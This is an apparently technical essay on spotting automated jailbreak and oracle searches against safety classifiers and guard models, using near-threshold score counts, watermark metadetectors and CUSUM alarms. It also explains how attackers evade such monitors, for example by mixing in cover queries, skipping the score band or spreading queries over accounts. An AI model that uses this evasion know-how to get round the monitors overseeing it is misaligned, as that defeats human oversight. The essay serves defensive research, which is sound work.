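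Attacks that don't involve images can also take many queries. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported on an automated search using one bit of information per query. The search needed roughly 660,000 queries against one company's safeguards and 800,000 against another's, and it drew many flags. The paper recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

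### Where the unflagged queries fall

Extra unflagged queries help the defender only if they score near the threshold, because scores far below it look like other users' scores. The line from 0.10 to 0.95 shows how much this depends on how the attacker avoids flags. Each search in this table locates the crossing to within 0.01.

| Where the attacker places the next query | Queries | Flags | Unflagged queries scoring at least 0.75 |
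|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway along the remaining interval | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| A fifth of the way along, from the passing end | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| In equal steps of 0.01, from the passing end | 70 | 1 | 5 |

The second search limits flags without wasting queries. If one flag counts as ten unflagged queries, the search totals 23, compared with 34 for halving and 79 for equal steps. An operator that counts only flags would barely notice it, but one that stores every score would have seven near the threshold. The counts would differ for another threshold.

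In the search with equal steps, 64 of the 69 unflagged queries score below 0.75, so only 7% are close to the threshold. A defender looking for a high share of near-threshold scores could miss this search, though the steady climb in scores from 0.11 to 0.80 would be easy to recognise.

An attacker can reduce the number of flags by moving queries to the passing side, but moving them too far makes them useless. Once the attacker knows that an input scoring 0.75 passes, they would learn nothing from a query scoring 0.30. In published attacks, Salmani and colleagues shift many of their queries toward the passing side but keep them close to the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks, and the ones that send the most unflagged queries usually start measuring the distance to the boundary from a point only about 1% beyond its last known position. Most of the huge number of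 unflagged queries these attacks send should therefore lie near the boundary, which helps the defender.

However, both papers measure closeness as a distance between images, while the defender has scores. How much a score changes over a short distance depends on the classifier.

### Classifiers that are almost always certain

Many classifiers give nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. A guard model is a language model trained to act as a classifier. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of this pattern in three widely used guard models, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard, where most predictions had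 a confidence between 90% and 100%.

With such a classifier, a search can close in on the boundary while its scores jump between extremes. The classifier calculates the score from a raw value, *z*. Suppose *z* rises linearly from −20 at the passing end to 30 at the flagged end. The threshold is still 0.80, or *z* = 1.39. Halving now produces these queries.

| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
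| Raw value *z* | 5.00 | −7.50 | −1.25 | 1.88 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| Score | 0.993 | 0.001 | 0.223 | 0.867 | 0.577 | 0.749 | 0.815 |

Only one of the seven scores is within 0.05 of the threshold, compared with five before, although the attacker has found where the scores cross it just as precisely. The convergence is much clearer in the raw values, *z*, whose distance from 1.39 falls from 3.61 at the first query to 0.10 at the last. A defender with this kind of classifier should store *z* and use it to define the near-threshold band.

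That may not help a classifier that ranks texts poorly. When Na limited the reasoning guard to a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful texts. Nearly all its scores were at the two extremes, which left no useful place for a stricter threshold and would leave none for a band.

A band that is usually empty can still be useful to the defender. Na's own guard, which gives a score without written reasoning, stops a reply as soon as the score reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.56 reduced the share of harmful replies it interrupted from 95.0% to 94.3%, so only about 0.7% of them had a highest score between those values. If ordinary traffic rarely lands in a band but an attacker's search does, even a few scores there are informative. The defender loses this signal if the attacker's queries also skip the band.

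Some newer guards spread their scores more evenly. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) trains guard models on five ordered levels of risk instead of two classes. The largest model's scores form five clusters, each overlapping mainly with its neighbours. The model picks the right level 71.5% of the time and is within one level 96.6% of the time. An attacker's search would probably leave a clearer trail of intermediate scores with such a guard, but innocent borderline requests, like the toxicology student's, would also get intermediate scores.

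The band's position also depends on the operator's policy. *FlexGuard* (2026) scores texts from 0 to 100 and suggests a threshold of 20 for strict services, 40 for moderate ones and 60 for permissive ones. A text that scores 38 is just below the moderate threshold, but a strict service would block it and a permissive one would have no reason to flag it. An operator that serves many businesses with different settings has to store each score with the threshold that applied to it.

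### Scores that don't mean what they seem to

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores can be read as probabilities. Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a classifier falls short of this. To compute it, a researcher groups the predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Na's guard had a calibration error of 4.3%. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models from 2024 or earlier, and the best had an average calibration error of 14.4% on users' prompts. On a set of jailbreak prompts, that model's calibration error was 34.9%, though it still classified most of them correctly.

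Queries gather at the threshold even when the classifier is poorly calibrated, because the attacker follows the verdicts, and those change at the threshold whether or not a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance that the text is forbidden. But poor calibration makes it hard to choose a band of scores to watch. A defender who picks the range from 0.70 to 0.80 to catch moderately suspicious texts may get texts that are more or less suspicious than expected. And because calibration was much worse on jailbreaks, a band that suits ordinary traffic may be too wide or too narrow for attacks.

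Correcting the calibration moves the band too. A standard method, temperature scaling, divides every *z* by the same number. With a divisor of 2, a text that used to score 0.80 now scores 0.67, and the old band from 0.70 to 0.80 becomes 0.60 to 0.67. If the operator forgets to adjust its settings, the range from 0.70 to 0.80 now contains texts that used to score between 0.84 and 0.94, which the classifier used to block and now lets through.

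### Searches that don't approach the threshold

An attacker who isn't guided by the classifier's verdicts has no particular reason to send queries that score near the threshold. In the case described in the previous section, for example, the prompt already passes the classifier and the attacker is trying to overcome the model's refusals. Another attacker may keep trying new ideas without refining any of them.

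In at least one test, repeating a first attempt from scratch worked better than letting the attacker learn from its failures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers monitors for Google's Gemini models, describes a test in which an attacking language model had ten turns to break through. After each turn, the attacker learned whether its attempt had got past the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the target. The researchers compared this with ten independent repeats of the first turn. If each repeat succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

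Success was fairly easy in that test, however. The initial attack prompt worked about 20% of the time, and at that rate, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed with a probability of 89%. An attacker would have little need to search. If the chance were one in a million, ten fresh tries would almost certainly fail, and feedback would help much more. The result still shows that the argument for clustering applies to efficient searches, and that a language model told about its failures doesn't necessarily search efficiently.

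Approaching the threshold gradually is also harder with text than the example of the line suggests, because there is usually no prompt exactly halfway between two others, and replacing one word can change the score a lot.

### How one word can move the score

Liu and colleagues gave guard models two inputs, a single space and the single word "unsafe". Llama-Guard's score, the probability it assigned to the input being unsafe, rose from 0.245 for the space to 0.818 for the word. That is enough to cross a blocking threshold of 0.80, although the word asks for nothing harmful. The score from WildGuard, another of the models, rose only from 0.005 to 0.080.

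Longer texts can have the same problem because of how a classifier combines evidence from many tokens. Suppose a classifier divides a text into five passages and calculates a raw value *z* for each. The values here are invented.

| Text | *z* of each passage | Score from the highest passage | Score from the average of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture notes that name a dangerous microbe once | −3, −3, −2.5, 2, −3 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
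| Request for help in growing it | 1.2, 1.5, 2, 1.4, 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

If the classifier uses only the highest passage score, the two texts get the same score, and a threshold of 0.80 blocks both. If it averages the top three passage scores, it blocks only the second text.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that monitor replies as a model writes them. Earlier training methods gave the most weight to a few high-scoring tokens, so the probes raised false alarms about harmless discussions between experts who used the same terms as attackers. The researchers trained a probe to check for agreement between eight stretches of text, each 16 tokens long, and penalised uneven scores within harmless conversations. At a false positive rate of 1% per exchange, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than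 earlier probes of this kind.

Spikes caused by single words make a score in the near-threshold band less reliable evidence of an attack. A student or a cook can land in the band because of one word, as the home cook did with a score of 0.72. An attacker who removes the one word responsible for a high score can drop from far above the threshold to far below it without scoring in the band.

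## Can closeness to the boundary give an attacker away?

The most direct test of this idea comes from research on digital watermarks, which are faint patterns hidden in pictures, films or sound recordings, usually to protect copyright. People who want to remove a watermark often query a watermark detector repeatedly. In 2014, researchers at the universities of Siena and Vigo designed a second detector to catch them by counting the queries close to the decision boundary.

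### How repeated queries remove a watermark

Suppose a studio wants to mark a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels. A secret random pattern tells it to brighten about half the pixels by 3 grey levels out of 255 and darken the rest by 3, which is too little for anyone to notice. To look for the mark, a detector that knows the pattern computes

score = (sum of the pixels to brighten − sum of the pixels to darken) / number of pixels

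where each pixel's value is its difference from the picture's average grey. In an unmarked picture the two sums nearly cancel, so the score is close to 0. The mark adds 3 to the score, and the detector flags a picture as marked at a threshold of 1.5.

The designer can calculate how often the detector will be wrong. If the pixels of ordinary pictures have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 50, the scores have a standard deviation of 50/√10,000, or 0.5. The threshold is then three standard deviations from both averages, so the detector misjudges about one picture in 740.

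*Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2017) gives the DVD copyright system as an example of a detector that strangers can query. The owner of a player sees only whether it accepts a disc. In an *oracle attack*, an attacker uses such verdicts to remove or forge a watermark, so most oracle attacks are decision-based attacks under an older name. In the sensitivity attack, which dates from 1997, the attacker changes one pixel at a time and uses the verdicts to learn the direction of the boundary.

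The sensitivity attack leaves a clear trace. Probing each pixel of the example picture once takes 10,000 queries. Changing one pixel by 100 grey levels moves the score by 0.01. If the attacker starts from a picture at the boundary, all 10,000 queries therefore score within 0.01 of the threshold.

Researchers have practised such attacks in public contests called Break Our Watermarking System. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) describes one that began with three marked pictures and an online detector that allowed 30 queries a day. At that rate, 10,000 queries would take 11 months. The organisers later lifted the limit. Designers also tried making the boundary jagged or random, but attackers could follow its smoothed outline or average out the randomness.

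### Counting the queries near the boundary

In *Are you threatening me?*, Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2014) added a metadetector, which monitors the queries sent to the watermark detector to determine whether an attack is under way. It doesn't change the watermark detector's own decisions.

The metadetector tests whether a batch of queries came from an attacker. The null hypothesis is that honest users sent the whole batch, which may contain any mixture of marked and unmarked pictures. The boundary test counts the queries that fall in a band around the boundary and raises an alarm if the count is high enough.

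The defender first sets a limit on false alarms, such as one honest batch in 1,000. The required count is then the smallest one that honest batches reach no more often than that. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, which aims to catch as many attacks as possible without exceeding the false-alarm limit.

In the watermark example, a band from 1.16 to 1.84 would contain about 1% of honest pictures. The share is the same for marked and unmarked pictures because their average scores are equally far from the threshold. An attacker who repeatedly halves the distance between a typical unmarked picture and a typical marked one would be inside the band by the fourth query and stay there.

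If each honest query independently has a probability *p* of falling in the band, the probability that at least *k* out of *N* do so is

P(at least k) = Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to N

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j queries out of N. The halving search in the previous section put five of its seven queries close to the threshold. With *p* = 1%, seven honest queries would include five or more in the band with a probability of about 2 in a billion.

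That figure depends on the queries being independent, and honest queries often aren't. A toxicology student asks many questions about poisons, so if one falls in the band, the next is more likely to as well. The table compares independent queries with an invented population in which one user in 50 is such a student. Half of each student's queries fall in the band, and none of the other users' queries do. In both columns, 1% of all honest queries fall in the band.

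| Of seven honest queries, number in the band | Independent queries | One user in 50 is a student |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 1 batch in 490 | 1 batch in 53 |
| At least 3 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 65 |
| At least 4 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 100 |
| At least 5 | 1 in 480 million | 1 in 220 |
| At least 6 | 1 in 144 billion | 1 in 800 |
| All 7 | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 6,400 |

When the users include students, an honest batch has five or more queries in the band about two million times as often as it would if queries were independent. With independent queries, the defender could raise an alarm at three queries in the band and keep false alarms to one batch in 1,000. With the students, the defender would have to wait until all seven queries were in the band to keep the same rate, and would miss the halving search, which puts only five there.

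Camera images can depend on each other even more strongly. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that when a camera stays still for a second, it sends nearly identical images, which caused many false alarms in several earlier detectors that looked for similar queries. The boundary test would have a similar problem. Nearly identical images usually get nearly identical scores, so if one frame falls in the band, the next few probably will too.

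Barni and colleagues found that a few queries were enough to reveal an attack. They assumed that honest queries are independent, which is reasonable when people submit unrelated pictures to a watermark detector but much less so for a chatbot, where each question often follows from the last.

### Hiding an attack among honest queries

The 2014 analysis also assumed that each batch was either entirely honest or entirely malicious. Tondi, Comesana-Alfaro and colleagues (2015), in *The Effectiveness of the Meta-Detection for Countering Oracle Attacks in Watermarking*, dropped that assumption and studied batches that mix honest and malicious queries. An attacker might add innocent queries as cover or share the detector with honest users, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

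Dilution helps the attacker, as the formula shows. Suppose five attack queries fall in the band and each honest query has an independent 1% chance of doing so. In a batch of 70, the five still stand out, because an entirely honest batch of that size has five or more in the band only about once in 1,400 times. In a batch of 700, about seven honest queries also fall in the band, bringing the total to about 12, which an entirely honest batch of that size reaches about one time in 20.

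Cover queries slow the attacker down because they reveal nothing about the boundary. An attacker who hides seven useful queries in a total of 700 has to send 100 times as many. With a limit of 30 a day, that would take more than three weeks instead of an afternoon.

The 2015 analysis was about when the metadetector's errors disappear as the signals get larger. According to the summary in Tondi and colleagues' 2017 paper, the boundary test is sure to find the attack only if the number of attack queries grows faster than the logarithm of the number of components in the signal, such as pixels. This requirement is mild, since going from 10,000 pixels to a million increases the logarithm by only 50%. But the defender can't work out from a growth rate how many attack queries are enough for a picture of a particular size.

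The defender also has to choose the batch size. If it is too large, the attack may succeed before the metadetector has received the whole batch. If it is too small, the attacker can spread the search over many batches, with only a few useful queries in each. With an alarm that updates after every query, the defender does not have to fix the size in advance.

### Looking for queries on a line

Halving leaves another clue, because every query is a blend of the same two pictures. If A is marked and B is unmarked, each query has the form

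query = ψA + (1 − ψ)B + rounding error

with ψ between 0 and 1. All such queries lie close to the straight line between A and B. According to Tondi and colleagues, virtually all oracle attacks search along lines like this.

Barni and colleagues had already proposed a test for this pattern alongside the boundary test. In one simulation, each signal had 20,000 components, and the variance of the signals was 8 to 12 times that of the rounding error. With only three queries, the probability of missing an attack was about 10⁻⁵⁰, at a false alarm probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Events that rare can't be counted in a simulation, so these figures depend on the researchers' assumption that the signals and errors follow bell curves.

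Three queries can be enough when one is a blend of the other two. If picture C is halfway between pictures A and B, then A + B − 2C contains only rounding error, which doesn't happen with three unrelated pictures.

The metadetector isn't told which queries to combine, so it finds the weighted sum of all the queries in the batch that comes closest to cancelling, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The variance of that sum from pixel to pixel is the smallest eigenvalue of the batch's covariance matrix, a table of how closely each pair of queries varies together. If the pictures have enough pixels, a variance of 10 and a rounding error with a variance of 1, the smallest eigenvalue is about 10 for three unrelated pictures and at most about 0.67 for A, B and C.

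In 2017, Tondi and colleagues adapted the line test to detect attackers who add cover queries. The most thorough version would try every subset of the batch. They calculated that this would take 892 years for 50 queries, at a million calculations per second, so they proposed faster tests, including one based on the smallest eigenvalue. On batches of 80 small signals, the faster tests took between 0.17 and 1.4 milliseconds.

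In simulations, the fast tests could find three useful queries on a line even when they were hidden among 297 cover queries. That much cover would require an attacker to send 100 times as many queries. Each signal had 400 components, and its variance was ten times that of the rounding error.

These results hold only if the pictures vary much more than the rounding error does. When Tondi and colleagues reduced the ratio of the two variances to 1.2, with 80 queries of 100 components each, the practical tests did little better than guessing. Each query must also have many more components than there are queries in the batch, because any 101 pictures of 100 pixels have some weighted sum that cancels exactly, even without an attack.

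The paper also gives a formula for an ideal test that already knows how the attack queries are arranged. As the signals get larger, such a test can reliably find three queries on a line if the batch size N satisfies

N < e^[(L − 1)(1/R − 1)²/4]

where L is the number of components and R is the ratio of the two variances. For L = 100 and R = 10, the limit is about 500 million queries. A real metadetector doesn't have that knowledge, so the formula shows only what might be possible at best.

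Results on photographs were weaker. Tondi and colleagues cut 1,338 photographs into small squares and tested batches of eight, half of them cover queries. They measured how well the results for honest batches separated from those for attacks, on a scale from 0 for no difference to 0.69 for no overlap. The smallest-eigenvalue test reached 0.15 with squares of 256 pixels and 0.26 with squares of 4,096. The two groups overlapped a lot, probably in part because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and so carry less separate information than they do in the model. Attacks would probably be easier to separate from honest batches with whole photographs, which have 48 times as many pixels as the largest squares.

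Unlike the boundary test, the line test doesn't use scores. Making the watermark ten times stronger barely changed its results. It could therefore still work if a classifier gives almost every input a score close to 0 or 1, which would weaken a count of near-threshold scores. But it requires the attacker's queries to be blends of earlier ones.

### Stopping someone from copying a decision tree

In *Forgotten Siblings*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) brought the boundary test from watermarking to machine learning, where they used it to protect decision trees. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions, such as whether a wine contains more than 11% alcohol. Each series of answers ends at a *leaf*, which gives the class.

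The attacker in this study wants to copy the whole decision tree, which somebody may be selling access to, rather than slip a forbidden input past a filter. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had published such an attack in 2016, using the online service BigML, which returned a confidence score with each answer. The attacker uses the scores to tell the tree's leaves apart, then finds the edges of each leaf by repeatedly halving the search range along each feature.

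Quiring and colleagues put a margin inside the edges of every leaf. They used the tree's training data to set its width, making it narrower where many ordinary cases lay close to an edge. For each leaf, the metadetector calculates the share of queries that fall in the margin. It raises an alarm if the average share over all leaves exceeds 0.3.

They tested this on five public data sets, repeating each test five times. They used half of each set to train the tree and fix the margins, and the other half to stand in for an honest user's queries. The results with the defence in the table are for a service that blocks the attacker as soon as the alarm goes off.

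| Data set | Average number of leaves | Queries to copy the tree, no defence | Queries before the block | Share of leaves copied | Share copied with cover queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% | 46% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% | 11% |

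Without cover queries, the attacker never copied more than a fifth of the leaves before the alarm. Quiring and colleagues also tried giving random answers after the alarm instead of blocking the attacker. The attack then kept finding boundaries that didn't exist, and it had copied no more of the tree when the researchers stopped it after a million queries.

The last column shows the results when the attacker sent 40 random cover queries for every useful one. This defeated the defence completely on Iris, the smallest tree, and exposed almost half the leaves of two others. It didn't help the attacker on College or Wine Quality. Random cover queries are inefficient because the metadetector averages over leaves, so the attacker needs cover in almost every leaf without knowing where the leaves are.

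An attacker who has some of the training data can choose better cover queries. With a tenth of the data and 40 cover queries for each useful one, the attacker copied 29% to 76% of the leaves. With half the data, the attacker copied all five trees in full. The defence therefore depends on the attacker not knowing what ordinary queries look like. For a chatbot, an attacker can easily find this out, since anyone can write ordinary questions or take them from public collections such as WildChat.

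No honest sequence ended with an average share above 0.2, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.3. But the study had only 25 honest sequences, five for each data set. Even if they were all independent, seeing no false alarms would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 11% per sequence. The reported shares also come from the end of each sequence. Shares fluctuate more near the beginning, when each leaf has received only a few queries, so an alarm that can go off at any time might be wrong more often than the final figures suggest.

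The honest queries were also separate cases from the same data set as the training data, which made them easier to tell apart from an attack. A real customer might check a hundred similar wines in a row, many of them close to the same boundary.

The alarms in the study came well before the attacker had a full copy of the tree, which is encouraging for early warning. However, a jailbreaker has to find only one way past the classifier, rather than the edges of every leaf. The detection delays ranged from 38 to 978 queries, and some attacks on a single classifier succeed with fewer than that.

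### Later tests on images

Researchers have since applied the boundary test to image classifiers. These choose among many classes instead of using a single threshold, so they need a different measure of closeness. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a method that counts a query as close to the boundary if its two most likely classes have almost the same probability. The method flags accounts that send many such queries.

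Image classifiers suit this method because training makes them very confident about ordinary images. *Closing the Gap* (2023) contrasts this with their low confidence on the images an attacker sends to locate a boundary. At the boundary, the two leading classes are equally likely, so neither can have a probability above one half. Ordinary users' photographs should therefore rarely look like boundary queries, unless they show something ambiguous.

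Lee and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this method. An attacker can spread queries over several accounts. And by the time the queries are close to the boundary, the attacker is probably close to success, so the alarm may come too late.

Lee and colleagues' own method looks for groups of similar queries, then checks whether the classifier's probabilities for them are related over time. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the probabilities should follow a pattern. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in similar frames from a surveillance camera. That is plausible for a still scene, but less so if someone walks slowly through the picture, because the probabilities would drift too.

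The method detected all the attacks in mixed sequences of honest and attack queries, with a false positive rate of at most 6% per sequence. Earlier methods detected 97%, with a false positive rate of up to 42%. This suggests that the order of the scores contains information that a simple count leaves out, as it did for the student and the attacker in the first section.

### What changes with a language classifier

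No published study appears to have run the boundary test on a text classifier or on language model safeguards, so the case for using near-threshold scores there is an extrapolation from watermarks, decision trees and images. Several things that make the test work for watermarks are different for text.

The designer of a watermark can keep honest queries away from the boundary by making the mark stronger. If the studio in the example doubled the strength of the mark from 3 to 6, the two averages would be 0 and 6, and the threshold would be 3. A band of the same width would then contain about one honest picture in 20 million instead of one in 100. The metadetector would hardly ever raise a false alarm, but the mark would be easier to see.

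The operator of a language classifier has no such control. As Quiring and colleagues note, a watermark's boundary can take almost any shape as long as the mark stays detectable, while a learned boundary has to fit existing data. People ask questions that are almost forbidden, and a more accurate classifier may correctly give them intermediate scores. The operator has to measure how often this happens, and do so again when the users, the classifier or the rules change. A single average isn't enough, because the false alarm rate also depends on how the near-threshold queries are spread among users, as the population with the students shows.

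Scores also measure distance less well. In the watermark example, the score changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so a score close to the threshold means that the picture is close to the boundary. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), which studies how attackers find out whether a record was in a model's training data, explains that confidence rises with distance from the boundary in linear models. In deep networks, its attackers had to estimate the distance by sending many altered copies of an input. A defender could do the same with each incoming prompt, but would have to run the classifier many times per request.

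The line test faces an even bigger obstacle with prompts, because they can't be blended as pictures can. A defender could represent each prompt as a long list of numbers, such as the activations inside a language model, and check whether successive prompts fall on a straight line. But an attacker who rewords a prompt has no reason to follow such a line. The departures from it would count as a very large rounding error in the formula for blended pictures, and the test did little better than guessing when that error was almost as large as the signal.

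A direct test could use existing mathematics. With recorded sequences of the kind described in the first section, a researcher could set the required count to keep false alarms per account below a fixed limit. The test would also have to include attackers who send ordinary questions as cover, because random cover queries defeated the boundary test on the smallest decision tree.

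## How can many weak scores be combined into one alarm?

A single score just below the threshold is weak evidence, since innocent users get such scores too. The boundary test combined scores by counting those in a band. A defender could also use the highest score, the average or a running sum of evidence, and the choice can change which user ranks as most suspicious.

In this invented example, three people each send ten queries. The classifier flags none of the queries because they all score below the threshold of 0.80. The near-threshold band runs from 0.70 up to 0.80.

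| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Home cook | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Novelist | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The running sum in the next table goes up by 3.40 for each query in the band and down by 0.35 for any other query, but never below zero.

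| Rule | Attacker | Home cook | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average score | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Queries in the band | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Running sum after ten queries | 12.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

Ranking by highest score puts the cook first because of one stray result. Ranking by average puts the novelist first because all of the novelist's questions are mildly suspicious. Only ranking by the count or the running sum puts the attacker first.

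Averages also don't account for persistence. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that if every turn of a conversation scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however many turns there are, and never reaches an alarm level of 0.7. Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of turns that look suspicious. It adds more if the scores rise or if the turns show signs of several kinds of attack. With this method, a conversation of four turns that each score 0.5 gets 0.95.

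This formula caught 534 of 588 attack conversations, with a false positive rate of 1.2% per conversation. But its scores came from matching known phrases, and Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from a collection of such phrases. It caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocent wording. And because the formula uses the share of suspicious turns, twenty suspicious turns out of twenty add no more to the score than four out of four.

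The same choice comes up within a single prompt, where a probe scores every token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe that averaged scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts. One that used the highest token scores missed none, but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The probe the researchers selected averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. The probes also differed in other ways, so how they combined scores may not explain all of the difference in results.

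The count and the running sum give the same result in the short example, but they diverge over time. If 1% of innocent queries fall in the band, a regular customer who sends 400 ends up with a count of about four, like the attacker. The operator could count only the last 50 queries, but would have to guess how long an attack lasts. With the running sum, ten ordinary queries cancel one in the band, so the customer's sum is usually close to zero.

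No rule for combining scores is best against every attack. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on detecting people who smuggle out a model's parameters through its replies, argues that each way of pooling scores depends on an assumption about the attacker. An average suits an attack that raises every score a little, and the highest score suits one that raises a single score a lot. A running sum suits an attacker's search that begins at some point and continues.

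### How much evidence one score provides

The amounts 3.40 and 0.35 come from comparing two probabilities. Suppose 1% of honest queries and 30% of attack queries fall in the band. An attack query is then 30 times as likely as an honest one to fall in the band, and this number is the *likelihood ratio*. For a query outside the band, the ratio is 0.70/0.99, or 0.71, which is slight evidence that the sender is honest.

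If the queries are independent, their ratios multiply. Three queries in the band and two outside it give 30³ × 0.71², or about 13,500. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the evidence from a query x is

ℓ(x) = ln [P(x if attacking) / P(x if honest)]

A query in the band adds ln 30 = 3.40, and any other query adds ln(0.70/0.99) = −0.35. On average, an attack query adds 0.30 × 3.40 − 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.78, and an honest query subtracts 0.31.

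The average of 0.78 is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the scores of attack queries and those of honest ones, which measures how quickly evidence of an attack builds up. If attack queries scored exactly like honest ones, the divergence would be zero and no rule could use the scores to tell them apart.

If one user in 100,000 is searching, a ratio of 13,500 raises the probability that the sender is an attacker to only about 12%.

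A band treats 0.71 and 0.79 alike, which loses information if attackers' scores cluster at one end. With enough examples, a defender can calculate a separate ratio for each score. A neural network can also learn the ratios from examples of both kinds of sequence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which is about detecting when a language model starts making things up, relies on a proof that ordinary training can recover the log-likelihood ratio.

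### The CUSUM rule

A plain sum of this evidence would fail against someone who had used an account innocently for a long time. After 1,000 honest queries the sum would be about −309, and an attacker would need about 400 queries just to get it back to zero. The CUSUM rule, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, prevents this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

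G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + ℓ_t), starting from G₀ = 0

Here G_t is the sum after query t, and the alarm goes off when G_t reaches a level h. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is the same as adding up the evidence from each possible starting point and keeping the largest total. The defender therefore doesn't need to know when the search began.

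The attacker's ten queries give these sums.

| Query | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | −0.35 each | 3.40 | −0.35 | 3.40 | 3.40 | −0.35 | 3.40 |
| Sum G | 0 | 3.40 | 3.05 | 6.46 | 9.86 | 9.51 | 12.91 |

The defender chooses the height h according to how many false alarms are acceptable. The average number of honest queries before a false alarm, which statisticians call the *average run length*, is at least e^h. Setting h to ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8 therefore guarantees an average of at least a million honest queries before a false alarm. The attacker's total in the table is just below 13.8 after ten queries, and an eleventh query in the band would set off the alarm.

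That attacker is unlucky to have four of six search queries in the band. If the expected 30% fall in the band, evidence grows by 0.78 per attack query, so detection takes about 18 queries (13.8/0.78). A service that handles 100 million honest queries a day could still get up to about 100 false alarms a day.

False alarms can be made much rarer with little added delay in detection. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average run length, which is the average number of queries before a false alarm, grows exponentially with the alarm threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. In this example, raising the average run length from a million queries to a billion adds nine queries to the delay.

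No other rule can do much better than CUSUM under the same assumptions. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, recounts his 1971 proof that CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. Lorden judged each rule by its worst case, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains is the longest average delay over every possible starting time and every possible history before it. CUSUM's average delay is longest when the history leaves the sum at zero, so an attacker gains nothing by building up a longer record of good behaviour.

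Xie and colleagues show that CUSUM can detect a change too small to see in a plot of the data. They draw random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and raise the average from 0 to 0.1 after the first 500. CUSUM detects the change after 60 more numbers. Halving the alarm threshold causes a false alarm at number 112, long before the change.

They contrast CUSUM with the Shewhart chart, an older rule from factory quality control that looks at each observation separately, much like an alarm on the highest score. In the band example, this rule could at best sound an alarm at every query in the band, which would set off false alarms for one in 100 honest queries.

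Network security provides a precedent. Attackers look for vulnerable computers by trying to connect to many addresses, and a single failed connection is only weak evidence of an attack. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) combines likelihood ratios over successive attempts. On records from two sites, this method needed only four or five attempts to detect a scanner, far fewer than earlier methods.

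### When the attacker adds cover queries

An attacker can reduce the share of queries in the band by mixing in ordinary questions. To reduce it from 30% to 2%, the attacker must limit the search to about one query in 29.

A test designed for a rate of 30% would almost never detect this attacker, because the sum would fall by an average of 0.27 per query. The sum rises on average only if more than about 9% of the queries are in the band. If the defender designs the test for 2% instead, each query in the band adds ln 2 = 0.69 and every other query subtracts 0.01. The sum then grows by an average of only 0.0039 per query, so detection takes about 3,500 queries.

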